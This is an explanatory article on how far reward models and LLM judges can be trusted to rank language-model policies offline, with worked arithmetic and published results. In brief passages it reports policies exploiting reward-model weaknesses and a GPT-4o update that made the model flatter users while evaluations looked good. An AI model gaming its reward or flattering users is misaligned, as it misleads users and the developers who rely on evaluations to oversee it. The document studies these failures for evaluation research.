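# Reward Models as Offline Evaluators of Policies, and How Far Their Rankings Can Be Trusted

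## Reward models, policies and offline evaluation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train reward models on records of choices people made between answers, and use the models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

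A reward model's scores can also be used to compare versions of an assistant. A developer with six candidates can run them all on the same prompts, average the scores for each, and keep the one with the highest average, without paying anyone to read the answers. Whether people would have picked the same version depends largely on what the scores mean.

### Policies and preference data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model π is a policy if we treat a prompt x as the situation and a whole answer y as the action, with π(y | x) as the probability that the model writes y in reply to x. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is much simpler than the classical setting, because one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode and the answer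 doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Two training checkpoints of one network count as two policies, as does one checkpoint sampled at two temperatures, since the probabilities differ. A prompt set is the fixed list of prompts used to compare policies.

Preference data come from people who compare two or more answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual result as trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Some projects get more pairs from each prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

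The standard test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. This number is easy to misread because Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement among annotators caps it at 60 to 70 percent on several older preference datasets, so a score of 68 percent there may be close to the best possible. A choice also does not show why the person made it. Someone who prefers one of two answers to a medical question may have valued its caution or its brevity, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the choice does not determine how the same person would judge two longer answers.

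### Training on comparisons

The usual training method rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. With r̂ for the reward model's score, it reads

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Suppose the model gives one answer a score of 2.3 and the other 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that about three out of four people would choose the first answer.

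Developers typically start from an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. For each pair of answers in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. If they chose the answer that scored 2.3, the loss is about 0.29. If they chose the other answer, the loss is about 1.39, and training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order, unless other data have the opposite effect.

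*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. They are that each answer has a fixed true worth, that each annotator adds a private bias to the worth of each answer and picks the one with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Real annotators surely violate all of these assumptions to some degree, but the formula is a convenient approximation that has worked well in practice.

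More importantly for evaluation, Sun and colleagues also contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of competing language models. Both use Bradley–Terry, but in Chatbot Arena each player is a model. They cite 130 models with over 1.7 million votes, an average of more than 26,000 matches per model. In reward modeling each player is a single answer, and a typical answer is compared only once, which is too little to estimate its strength. The network therefore has to predict the score from the text, and when it scores a new policy's answers, it is predicting people's view of answers that no one has compared with anything.

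### A free constant for every prompt

Look again at the formula. If both scores rise by 100, to 102.3 and 101.2, the difference is still 1.1 and so is everything the training loss depends on. The shift can also be different for each prompt. Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and define r̂′(x, y) = r̂(x, y) + c(x). Then

r̂′(x, y₁) − r̂′(x, y₂) = r̂(x, y₁) + c(x) − r̂(x, y₂) − c(x) = r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂),

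and no quantity of same-prompt comparisons can tell r̂′ from r̂. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent, and show that they also lead to the same best policy in RLHF training. For training, then, the constant is harmless. Anyone who wants definite scores has to add a convention, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains for the statistical model in general; Rafailov and colleagues mention one common choice, shifting the scores so that they average zero.

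The difference between two scores on the same prompt is the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. But a 4.0 on a cooking question and a 1.5 on a tax question do not show that the cooking answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025) states more generally that scores can be compared only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

Raw scores carry some information across prompts, although ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four rated answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 percent of the whole pool. With raw scores from six open reward models, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random pick. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every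 same-prompt comparison unchanged but made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which shows that the differences in score level between prompts had held real information. Pairwise accuracy does not show how much of this information a model's scores contain. Among small models that the two researchers trained, the version with the best pairwise accuracy (0.761 against 0.753) picked a worse set than a version whose training also rewarded matching each prompt's average rating.

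Scores from two different reward models are even less comparable, because their scale can differ as well as their additive constant. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model depends only on the ratio of reward size to choice noise, so doubling both leaves its predictions unchanged. A reward model's scores may therefore be widely spread only because the raters it learned from agreed with each other. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) rescales scores within each prompt before computing anything on several reward models.

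### The value of a policy

Write r(x, y) for the true reward, the judgment that the reward model ought to predict, usually that of human raters. The value of a policy on a set of m prompts is its average true reward:

V(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ E[r(xᵢ, y)], with y drawn from π(· | xᵢ).

Nobody has r for every answer, so a reward model used as an evaluator supplies r̂ instead. The developer can draw k answers from the policy for each of the m prompts, score them all, and take the mean of the mk scores as the estimate V̂(π). V̂ need not be in the same units as V, which might be a rating from 0 to 4. To rank policies correctly, it only has to put them in the same order as V does.

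Scoring both policies on the same prompts cancels the free constant when their averages are compared. Suppose policy A scores 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, and policy B scores 2 and −3. The averages are 1 and −0.5, so A leads by 1.5. Now add 10 to every score on the second prompt, which fits the human comparisons equally well. The averages become 6 and 4.5, and A still leads by 1.5. But if A had answered only the first prompt and B only the second, A would lead by 6 under the original scores and trail by 4 under the shifted ones. A developer can create this problem by accident, for instance by dropping the prompts on which one policy timed out but keeping them for the other.

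Researchers check an evaluator against people by ranking the same policies by the evaluator's scores and by human judgments, then computing a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of policies that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five policies form ten pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the policies' ranks.

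### Training, selecting, evaluating

In RLHF, a reward model serves as a training signal. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over answers from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Without this penalty or a similar limit, the score can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall, a problem called overoptimization.

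A reward model can also select among a policy's answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

Evaluating whole policies requires more of a reward model's scores than selecting good answers does. Sun and colleagues argue that for selection, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so any rescaling that preserves the order will do. Comparing policies by their average scores also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose people would rate policy A's answers to two prompts 5 and 5, and policy B's answers 0 and 9. A is better on average, 5 to 4.5. An evaluator that returned the squares of these ratings would order every pair of answers correctly but put B ahead on average, 40.5 to 25.

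A reward model's skill at one task is weak evidence of its skill at another. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the right answer out of four, and compares their scores with how well they perform in actual use. Across 113 reward models, test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. The link was much weaker in 17 RLHF training runs. Reward models with test scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy they were training. Neither experiment tested how well reward models rank policies. The closest precedent for that is in machine translation, where researchers have long tested automatic metrics separately on single outputs and on whole systems, and have found that the two results do not always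 agree (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*).

### Two meanings of offline

"Offline evaluation" can mean that the developer runs the new policy, collects fresh answers and scores them without human involvement. Annotators produced the preference data earlier. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this separation of reward learning from policy training among the main practical attractions of reward models, because it lets developers use unlabelled episodes and test the reward model on its own.

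The phrase can also mean that nobody runs the new policy at all. The developer has only a log of answers that some earlier policy gave, perhaps with users' reactions, and has to infer from it how the new policy would have done. Estimation from logs is an older and harder problem, because the log may contain few of the answers that the new policy would give. With language models fresh answers are usually easy to get, as generating one costs very little next to having a person judge it. (A third usage turns up in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey: testing a reward model against known rewards without training any policy on it.)

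### Judges, unit tests and benchmarks

An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to do a reward model's job. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the model to compare two assistants' answers, ignore their length and order, and pick a winner or declare a tie. The judge needs no preference training of its own, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. An ordinary reward model scores each answer alone and gives no reasons, and changing its criteria requires new data and retraining.

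Even so, reward models and judges are close to interchangeable in use. Malik and colleagues rank them on one leaderboard, where in mid-2025 a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1 and Google's far more general Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5. They also share weaknesses. Gehrmann collects findings that both kinds favor long answers, confident wording, or style over content. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the experiment on prompt levels with two Claude models as judges, subtracting the prompt averages again made the selection worse. Findings about judges therefore often hold for reward models too, especially findings about averaging, because the arithmetic does not depend on what produced the scores. The exceptions come from the format of the evaluation. A judge that compares two answers side by side may favor whichever comes first, which cannot happen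 with a model that scores them one at a time. The free constant comes from Bradley–Terry training, so a judge that rates answers on a stated scale does not inherit it in the same way.

A unit test is a program that checks one specific property, such as whether a function returns the right output or whether a text avoids the letter u. It rarely makes mistakes about that property, but it measures nothing else. A fixed benchmark is a list of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, often by comparison with a reference solution. A reward model supplies only the marking, but it can mark answers to any prompt, including those with no reference solution, such as a request for advice on stage fright. There is less need for a learned evaluator when a reference solution exists. Gehrmann observes that in mathematics even model-based checkers mostly match the final answer against the known one.

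## The argument for letting a reward model rank policies

Developers let a reward model rank policies mainly because having people rank them is slow and expensive. Meta used a reward model this way when it built Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, and was unusually open about the process.

### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta trained the chat version in successive rounds, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each round produced several ablations, which are variants that differ in some part of the training. To choose among them, the team first looked at how much the scores from its latest reward models had risen. Human raters then judged only the major versions.

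Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, using public datasets and over a million comparisons from its own annotators. On Meta's own test pairs, the helpfulness model had a pairwise accuracy of 63.2 percent and the safety model 64.5 percent, but accuracy depended heavily on how different the two answers were. The helpfulness model's accuracy was 80.7 percent on pairs where annotators had called the chosen answer significantly better. It fell to 54.7 percent where they had called it negligibly better or were unsure, though mistakes on such near-ties have little effect on an average score.

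The team also had three annotators rate answers to a set of test prompts on a 7-point scale. The reward scores tracked these ratings well overall, even though the reward models had learned only from comparisons. The team was also concerned about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It therefore scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data, and found no divergence between the two. This check was weaker than it looks, since Meta's own reward models had also learned partly from public preference data. In the next round, annotators compared answers from the new version and the previous one, which gave Meta a human comparison at no extra cost.

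Touvron and colleagues admit that their reward models may have favored Llama 2. According to those models, the chat version overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. When GPT-4 judged instead, Llama 2's lead shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60 percent of the time. Human raters saw almost no lead. On about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5 percent, so it won about 53 percent of those that had a winner. The prompts differed between evaluations, so these figures don't measure the bias exactly, but the lead was smaller when the judge was less connected to Llama 2's training.

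A rising average can also hide a decline in a particular skill. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, even though the models had kept improving overall. The team noticed this through qualitative analysis and dealt with it by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data.

### Choosing checkpoints in 2025 and 2026

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) uses a reward model to choose checkpoints. Every 25 training steps, it samples 32 answers to each of 128 fixed prompts and scores all 4,096 answers with the reward model. It averages the ten best scores for each prompt, averages those results over all the prompts, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest result. This measure differs slightly from the policy value defined earlier, because it favors a policy that sometimes writes excellent answers over one that always writes decent ones.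 The reward model makes such frequent evaluation practical, since paying people to read 4,096 answers every 25 steps would be prohibitively expensive.

*PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, picks the checkpoint with the training reward itself. The LLM judge that supplies the reward during training also grades each checkpoint on new questions. This guards against a policy that has memorized the training questions, but not against one that has learned to produce what this judge scores highly, so the project relies on four separate benchmarks for that. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a rule that needs less compute, ranking checkpoints by their average reward on the hardest samples from the most recent training steps.

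Reports on large models more often describe LLM judges and benchmarks in this role. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple improved its models in languages other than English by repeatedly changing and re-evaluating them. One of its two measures was AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4o, compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Apple tuned prompts until the automatic results agreed well with human evaluations, and says this let it iterate faster. *Olmo 3* (2025) also uses AlpacaEval, but replaces the original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1 for reliability and to save about 90 percent of the inference cost. Scores from before and after such a switch aren't comparable, because the two judges have different biases.

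Evaluation can be the slowest part of development even without human raters. Cohere built its Command A model by merging, which means averaging the weights of several specialized models, and tried many different mixtures. Making a mixture takes very little compute, but *Command A* (2025) calls evaluation "a significant bottleneck", and 500 metrics informed the final model. Cohere used its reward model to rank and filter answers for the training data, not to evaluate the mixtures.

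### The five premises

Why should a higher average score mean a better policy? The argument needs something like these five premises:

1. The reward model agrees with people more often than chance.
2. Its errors on single answers average out over many prompts.
3. The error that remains in the average is about equal across policies.
4. All this still holds for policies and prompts on which nobody has checked the reward model.
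5. Nobody trained or selected the policies to raise this reward model's score.

If they all hold, and the developer scores enough answers, the policy with the higher average is very probably the better one.

Agreement above chance is the easiest premise to satisfy and the only one that pairwise accuracy tests directly. Meta's reward models satisfied it by a wide margin. Even human graders disagreed with each other on about 20 to 30 percent of Apple's preference data.

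A mediocre reward model can be useful for ranking policies because averaging over many prompts cancels out some of its errors. A model that misjudges a third of all response pairs may still correctly identify the better of two policies over a thousand prompts. This works only if the errors are unrelated to each other. If the reward model overrates long answers on every prompt, the average error will be as large over a thousand prompts as over ten.

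The premise of equal error is needed because averaging doesn't remove systematic error. If a reward model overrates long answers, that doesn't bias a comparison of two policies whose answers are equally long. But if one policy has learned to write twice as much, it gets a higher score for length alone.

Developers try to make the premise about unchecked policies hold. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers unlike those it learned from, so Meta collected fresh comparisons of its latest models before each new round of tuning. Alibaba trained the reward model described in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) on answers sampled at different temperatures from checkpoints at various stages of three training methods. These measures make it more likely, but not certain, that the next policy's answers will resemble those the reward model was trained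 on.

Developers break the last premise most openly. Meta used its reward models both to rank Llama 2 policies and to choose the answers those policies learned from. Retraining the reward models each round reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the new models share much of their data with the old ones. The problem may also get worse as policies improve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model is small. NVIDIA responded by training a much larger reward model, and it also tests the policy on internal chat benchmarks after each round of RLHF.

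OpenAI ran into a version of this problem without using a reward model for the final comparison. Its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o caused the model to flatter users. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI says in *expanding on sycophancy* that it believes the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Yet its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and so had its A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, those A/B tests measured engagement time and the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used as a training reward.

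### Policy bias

A little algebra shows why equal error matters so much. Suppose that the reward model's score r̂ and the true reward r are on one scale, say from 0 to 1. The bias of a policy π is the average amount by which the reward model overrates its answers:

b(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ E[r̂(xᵢ, y) − r(xᵢ, y)], with y drawn from π(· | xᵢ).

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. So b(π) = V̂(π) − V(π), if V̂(π) stands for the average score over so many answers that chance no longer matters. Each policy's score is therefore its true value plus its bias, V̂(π) = V(π) + b(π). Writing this out for policies A and B and subtracting gives

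V̂(A) − V̂(B) = [V(A) − V(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)].

The gap that the developer sees is the true gap plus the difference between the two biases. Take true values of 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, so that A is better by 0.04:

| Bias of A | Bias of B | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.70 | 0.66 | A |
| +0.05 | +0.08 | 0.67 | 0.66 | A |
| +0.01 | +0.08 | 0.63 | 0.66 | B |

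When the reward model is equally biased on both policies, both scores are wrong, but their order and the gap between them are right. In the last row, the score for A is almost exactly right, but the ranking is wrong because A's score doesn't share B's bias. Correcting the score of only one policy can therefore make a comparison worse.

The order is correct as long as b(B) − b(A) is smaller than A's true lead, here 0.04. More prompts would not correct the order in the last row, because they reduce only chance variation, which the formula already leaves out. The free constant for each prompt still cancels if both policies answer the same prompts.

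The same reasoning covers a whole list of policies. The reward model puts them all in the right order if the difference between the largest and the smallest bias is less than the smallest true gap between neighbors on the list. With six candidates whose true values are at least 0.02 apart, the biases have to stay within 0.02 of each other. (This is sufficient but not necessary, since biases that happen to favor the better policies do not disturb the order.)

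It's hard to say in general whether similar policies are easier to rank. Two ablations from one training round probably produce responses of similar length and tone, so the reward model's bias should be similar for both, but their true values may also be close. Policies from different companies may differ more in both bias and true value. Meta trusted its reward models to choose among its own ablations but was wary of using them for comparisons with ChatGPT, which makes sense if the biases differ more between companies than within one. Researchers have measured such differences directly, and a developer can estimate and correct for them with a sample of human ratings.

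### Ranking needs less than measuring

A developer who wants to know how good a policy is needs the reward model's bias to be close to zero or known. To learn how much better policy A is than policy B, the developer only needs the bias to be the same for both. If the developer only wants to know which is better, the biases can differ, as long as the difference is smaller than the true gap between A and B.

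An evaluator can therefore be wrong about every number and still be useful. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning, using four LLM judges and a group of human annotators. Individual judges preferred the trained policy in 56.7 to 62.0 percent of comparisons. By majority vote, the judges gave it 63.3 percent wins and 13.3 percent losses, while the humans gave it 50.7 percent wins and 8.7 percent losses, with far more ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 83 percent of comparisons according to the judges and 85 percent according to the humans. The judges agreed with the humans that the trained policy was better, but whether they overstated the improvement depends on how ties are counted. The study was small and its annotators were not experts. A lead this large is also easy to detect, so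 choosing between two ablations would be a harder test.

Some decisions require accurate scores as well as the right order. A company may have decided to release a model only if people would find at least 65 percent of its answers acceptable. With a bias of +0.08, both policies in the example appear to meet that threshold, at 0.70 and 0.66, but neither actually does. The size of the lead can also matter, for example if A costs twice as much to run as B. In the second row of the table, the reward model ranks the policies correctly but shows a lead of 0.01 instead of 0.04, and the developer may reasonably conclude that A isn't worth the extra money.

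### Are reward models just evaluation metrics?

Researchers evaluated generated text automatically long before RLHF, especially in machine translation, and much of what they learned applies here. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are essentially the same thing, models that predict human judgments of quality, and that two research communities study them under different names and repeat each other's mistakes.

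The evidence for the separation comes from Gehrmann, who sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10 percent of citations went from one field to another. Papers on reward models made almost 40 percent of their citations within their own field. The method is crude, since it assigns a cited paper to the reward-model field if its title or abstract contains "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy", so a paper on robot control would count. Even so, the low share of citations between fields is hard to dismiss.

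Two small experiments are meant to show what is lost through the separation. In the first, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with only 550 million parameters, on a test of translation judgments from a reward-model benchmark. On hard pairs translated from English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the better translation 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for GPT-4o. From English into German it also beat GPT-4o, 68 percent to 61, but was a point behind another language model, Aya Expanse. For translations into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, with 59 percent against 71 from German and 59 against 77 from Chinese. These results are good for such an old and small model, but they don't show that metrics are better in general.

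The second experiment tested how well automated judges can tell whether a summary is supported by the article it summarizes. A metric trained for this task correlated with human labels at 0.59, while prompted language models reached only 0.42 to 0.50. The metric had the advantage of training data from the same benchmark, and Gehrmann acknowledges that other researchers have found prompted judges ahead of dedicated metrics in similar tests. A side result is more troubling for the averaging premise. Two strong reasoning models gave the same verdict 89 percent of the time, whereas human raters agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. Apparently the two models relied on similar features of the text. If so, they will often be wrong together, and a second judge's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it seems.

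Neither experiment includes a reward model trained on preferences; all the language models in them were prompted judges. That matters less if prompted judges and trained reward models are interchangeable, and the distinction between them is becoming less clear. Lambert's textbook covers LLM judges as part of generative reward modeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests both on the same seven benchmarks. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 88.6, and a panel of the language models that had helped label its data averaged 86.0. The panel did better on two benchmarks, one of which tests correctness, while the reward model did better mostly on questions of taste.

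Metrics research separately tests how well a metric ranks whole systems, and that test is the most useful thing to borrow for ranking policies. RewardBench 2 compares single answers and never ranks the systems that wrote them. By Gehrmann's own definition, this makes it closer to the opposite of a whole-system test, although Gehrmann says it resembles one.

Metrics and reward models also differ. A metric usually measures one well-defined quality, such as whether a summary is faithful, and different organizations can share it. A reward model has to cover everything its developer wants, including when to refuse a request, so it reflects one company's policies and may do badly on a public benchmark for that reason alone. Gehrmann accepts these differences and recommends that the two fields share methods without merging.

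Goodhart's law is another reason to distinguish between using a model as an evaluator and using it as a training reward, even when the same model serves as both. Researchers introduced BLEURT in 2020 as a metric for generated text, tested it against human ratings of translations, and then tried it as a reward for training translation systems. A high BLEURT score was decent evidence of quality for the systems in the earlier tests, but it is much weaker evidence for a system trained with BLEURT as its reward.

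## From accuracy on single pairs to a correct ranking of policies

Reward models misjudge a large share of single comparisons. They can still rank policies correctly if the first two premises hold, namely that they are right more often than chance and that their errors average out over many prompts. Working out how many prompts this takes is mostly arithmetic.

### What averaging does to errors

Suppose people compare one answer from policy A with one from policy B on each of many prompts, and A wins 55 percent of the time. An evaluator judges the same pairs and picks the true winner 66 percent of the time, no matter which policy wrote it. It then credits A with 66 percent of the comparisons that A truly won and 34 percent of those that B truly won. A's reported share of wins is

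0.55 × 0.66 + 0.45 × 0.34 = 0.363 + 0.153 = 0.516.

A still comes out ahead, by less. If p is A's true share of wins and q is the evaluator's accuracy, the reported share is

½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

With q = 0.66, the factor 2q − 1 is 0.32, so the measured lead is about a third of the true lead. The factor is positive for any accuracy above one half, so under these assumptions even an evaluator slightly better than chance ranks the policies correctly given enough comparisons.

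Ranking the policies correctly can take many prompts, though. The standard error of a share near one half is 0.5/√n for n prompts, so a lead of d over 50 percent equals two standard errors when n = 1/d². With that many prompts, the better policy comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. The required n is 400 with human votes, where d is 0.05, and about 3,900 with the evaluator, where d is 0.016.

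| Evaluator's accuracy | Reported share for A (true share 55%) | Prompts needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | 400 |
| 90% | 54.0% | 625 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 66% | 51.6% | about 3,900 |
| 60% | 51.0% | 10,000 |
| 55% | 50.5% | 40,000 |

A larger true gap between the policies reduces the number of prompts needed. If A wins 65 percent of comparisons, the evaluator with 66 percent accuracy needs only about 430. Even 3,900 prompts are practical when no person has to read the answers, so a mediocre evaluator can be more useful than a small panel of excellent ones.

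The calculation is too pessimistic in that it counts every disagreement with a human vote as the evaluator's mistake, when people also disagree with each other. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every prompt, with the majority for A on 62.5 percent of prompts and for B on the rest. A then gets 55 percent of the votes, as before. An evaluator that always picks the majority's favorite agrees with only 70 percent of single votes, yet it gives A 62.5 percent of the wins, a larger lead than A has in the votes.

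In another respect the calculation is far too optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate whichever policy wins. If A truly won 550 of 1,000 comparisons and B won 450, and the evaluator judges 330 of each policy's wins correctly, its accuracy is again 66 percent. But it credits 220 of A's wins to B and only 120 of B's wins to A, so A's reported share is 45 percent and B wrongly ranks first. Adding prompts doesn't correct this, and the accuracy figure is the same as when the evaluator is equally accurate on both policies' wins. Whether errors average out depends on how they are divided between the two policies, which a test can't show if its pairs aren't labelled by policy.

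### Ranking 20 chatbots

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that tests reward models on single comparisons and whole rankings using the same data. The data come from Chatbot Arena votes and contain 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages, between 20 language models such as Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, and each pair of models is compared about 84 times.

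For every reward model, the team computed pairwise accuracy, leaving out comparisons that users had called a tie. Since the data also record which model wrote which answer, the reward model's choices produce a ranking of the 20 models as well. The team compared this ranking with the human one. Some of the results:

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
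|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Length only | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.2% | 0.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Athene-RM-70B disagreed with a third of the votes and still ranked the models almost as people did. Over 1,600 comparisons, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 1.25 percentage points, and correcting for the shrinkage at 66.6 percent accuracy raises it to a little under 4 points. The close match in rankings is therefore unsurprising if most of the models are further apart than that.

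Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in the last row, had the lowest accuracy of all the reward models tested but the highest correlation. Its errors must have been spread fairly evenly across the 20 models. The length rule, which picks the longer answer, was more accurate than Skywork's model, at 59.8 percent. It should have ranked the 20 models reasonably well if its errors had been even, but under this rule a model that habitually writes long answers wins too often on every kind of prompt. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the rule's accuracy was 6 percent. Starling-RM-34B's accuracy on these comparisons was only 39 percent, so a trained reward model can also be strongly biased toward longer answers.

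All the reward models beat chance on the Arena votes, as the first premise requires. Frick and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell correct from incorrect answers that a single language model had written to the same question, and some scored below 50 percent. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct program in 44 percent of pairs on a set of coding problems, although it reached 73 percent in mathematics. An evaluator can therefore satisfy the premise on average but violate it on one kind of prompt, and a prompt set with a lot of coding would then push the ranking in the wrong direction.

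### Policies of similar quality

The 20 models in PPE came from many companies and ranged from small open models to the best of their time. A developer choosing between two checkpoints has a harder problem. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how ranking accuracy changes as the policies get closer in quality. They used 12 language models as judges to rank 18 others on the prompts of two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena's ratings.

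The best setups ranked all 18 models very well. GPT-4o, scoring single answers on Arena Hard, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The first premise did not hold for weak judges such as Llama 2 7B, which had a correlation of −0.13 on AlpacaEval.

The team then computed Kendall's tau only on pairs of models whose Arena ratings differed by less than a threshold, which they lowered step by step. They excluded pairs with overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals, because the human votes couldn't separate those either. Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, tau fell by 0.25 among pairs about 40 rating points apart, roughly the distance between Qwen1.5-72B and an early GPT-4. This means an additional one in eight pairs was in the wrong order.

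On the Arena's scale, a gap of 40 points means that the stronger model wins about 56 percent of comparisons, which is close to the example worked out above. If an evaluator with 66 percent accuracy and errors that fall evenly on both models compared two such models directly on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, it would order them correctly only about 85 percent of the time. Some of the decline may therefore be due to chance, which more prompts would reduce. The rest would be bias toward particular models, and the experiment does not separate the two. It is also weak evidence about checkpoints of one model, which usually differ less in style.

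Gao and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of judge calls, using more prompts worked better than comparing more pairs of models on each prompt, as one would expect if errors on the same prompt are related. How the scores were combined also mattered, but no method was always best. When Llama 3.1 70B scored single answers on AlpacaEval, ranking models by their mean score gave a correlation of 0.56, while turning the scores into wins and losses on each prompt gave 0.88. Many of its scores were nearly identical, and the conversion kept the small differences within each prompt. But when Mixtral was the judge on Arena Hard, the mean gave 0.67 and the conversion gave 0.27.

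Evaluators of factual accuracy also have trouble ranking systems of similar accuracy. *Verify with Caution* (2025) tested two of these evaluators on datasets with answers from about six systems each. On average, GPT-4 Turbo put 26 percent of system pairs in the wrong order, and a specialized 7-billion-parameter model put 20 percent in the wrong order. Most of the systems were too close to rank confidently from the human labels, so it is hard to know how much of the error comes from the evaluators.

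### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Averaging over prompts doesn't help best-of-n selection, because the evaluator makes a separate choice for each prompt and a lucky choice on one doesn't undo an error on another. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how misleading an overall correlation can be in this case.

The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all from Llama models of 70 or 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Over all 20,000 answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level many developers would accept. But for each prompt, the answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best one only 31.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent for a random pick. Choosing answers this way captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect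 selection would have brought over random choice.

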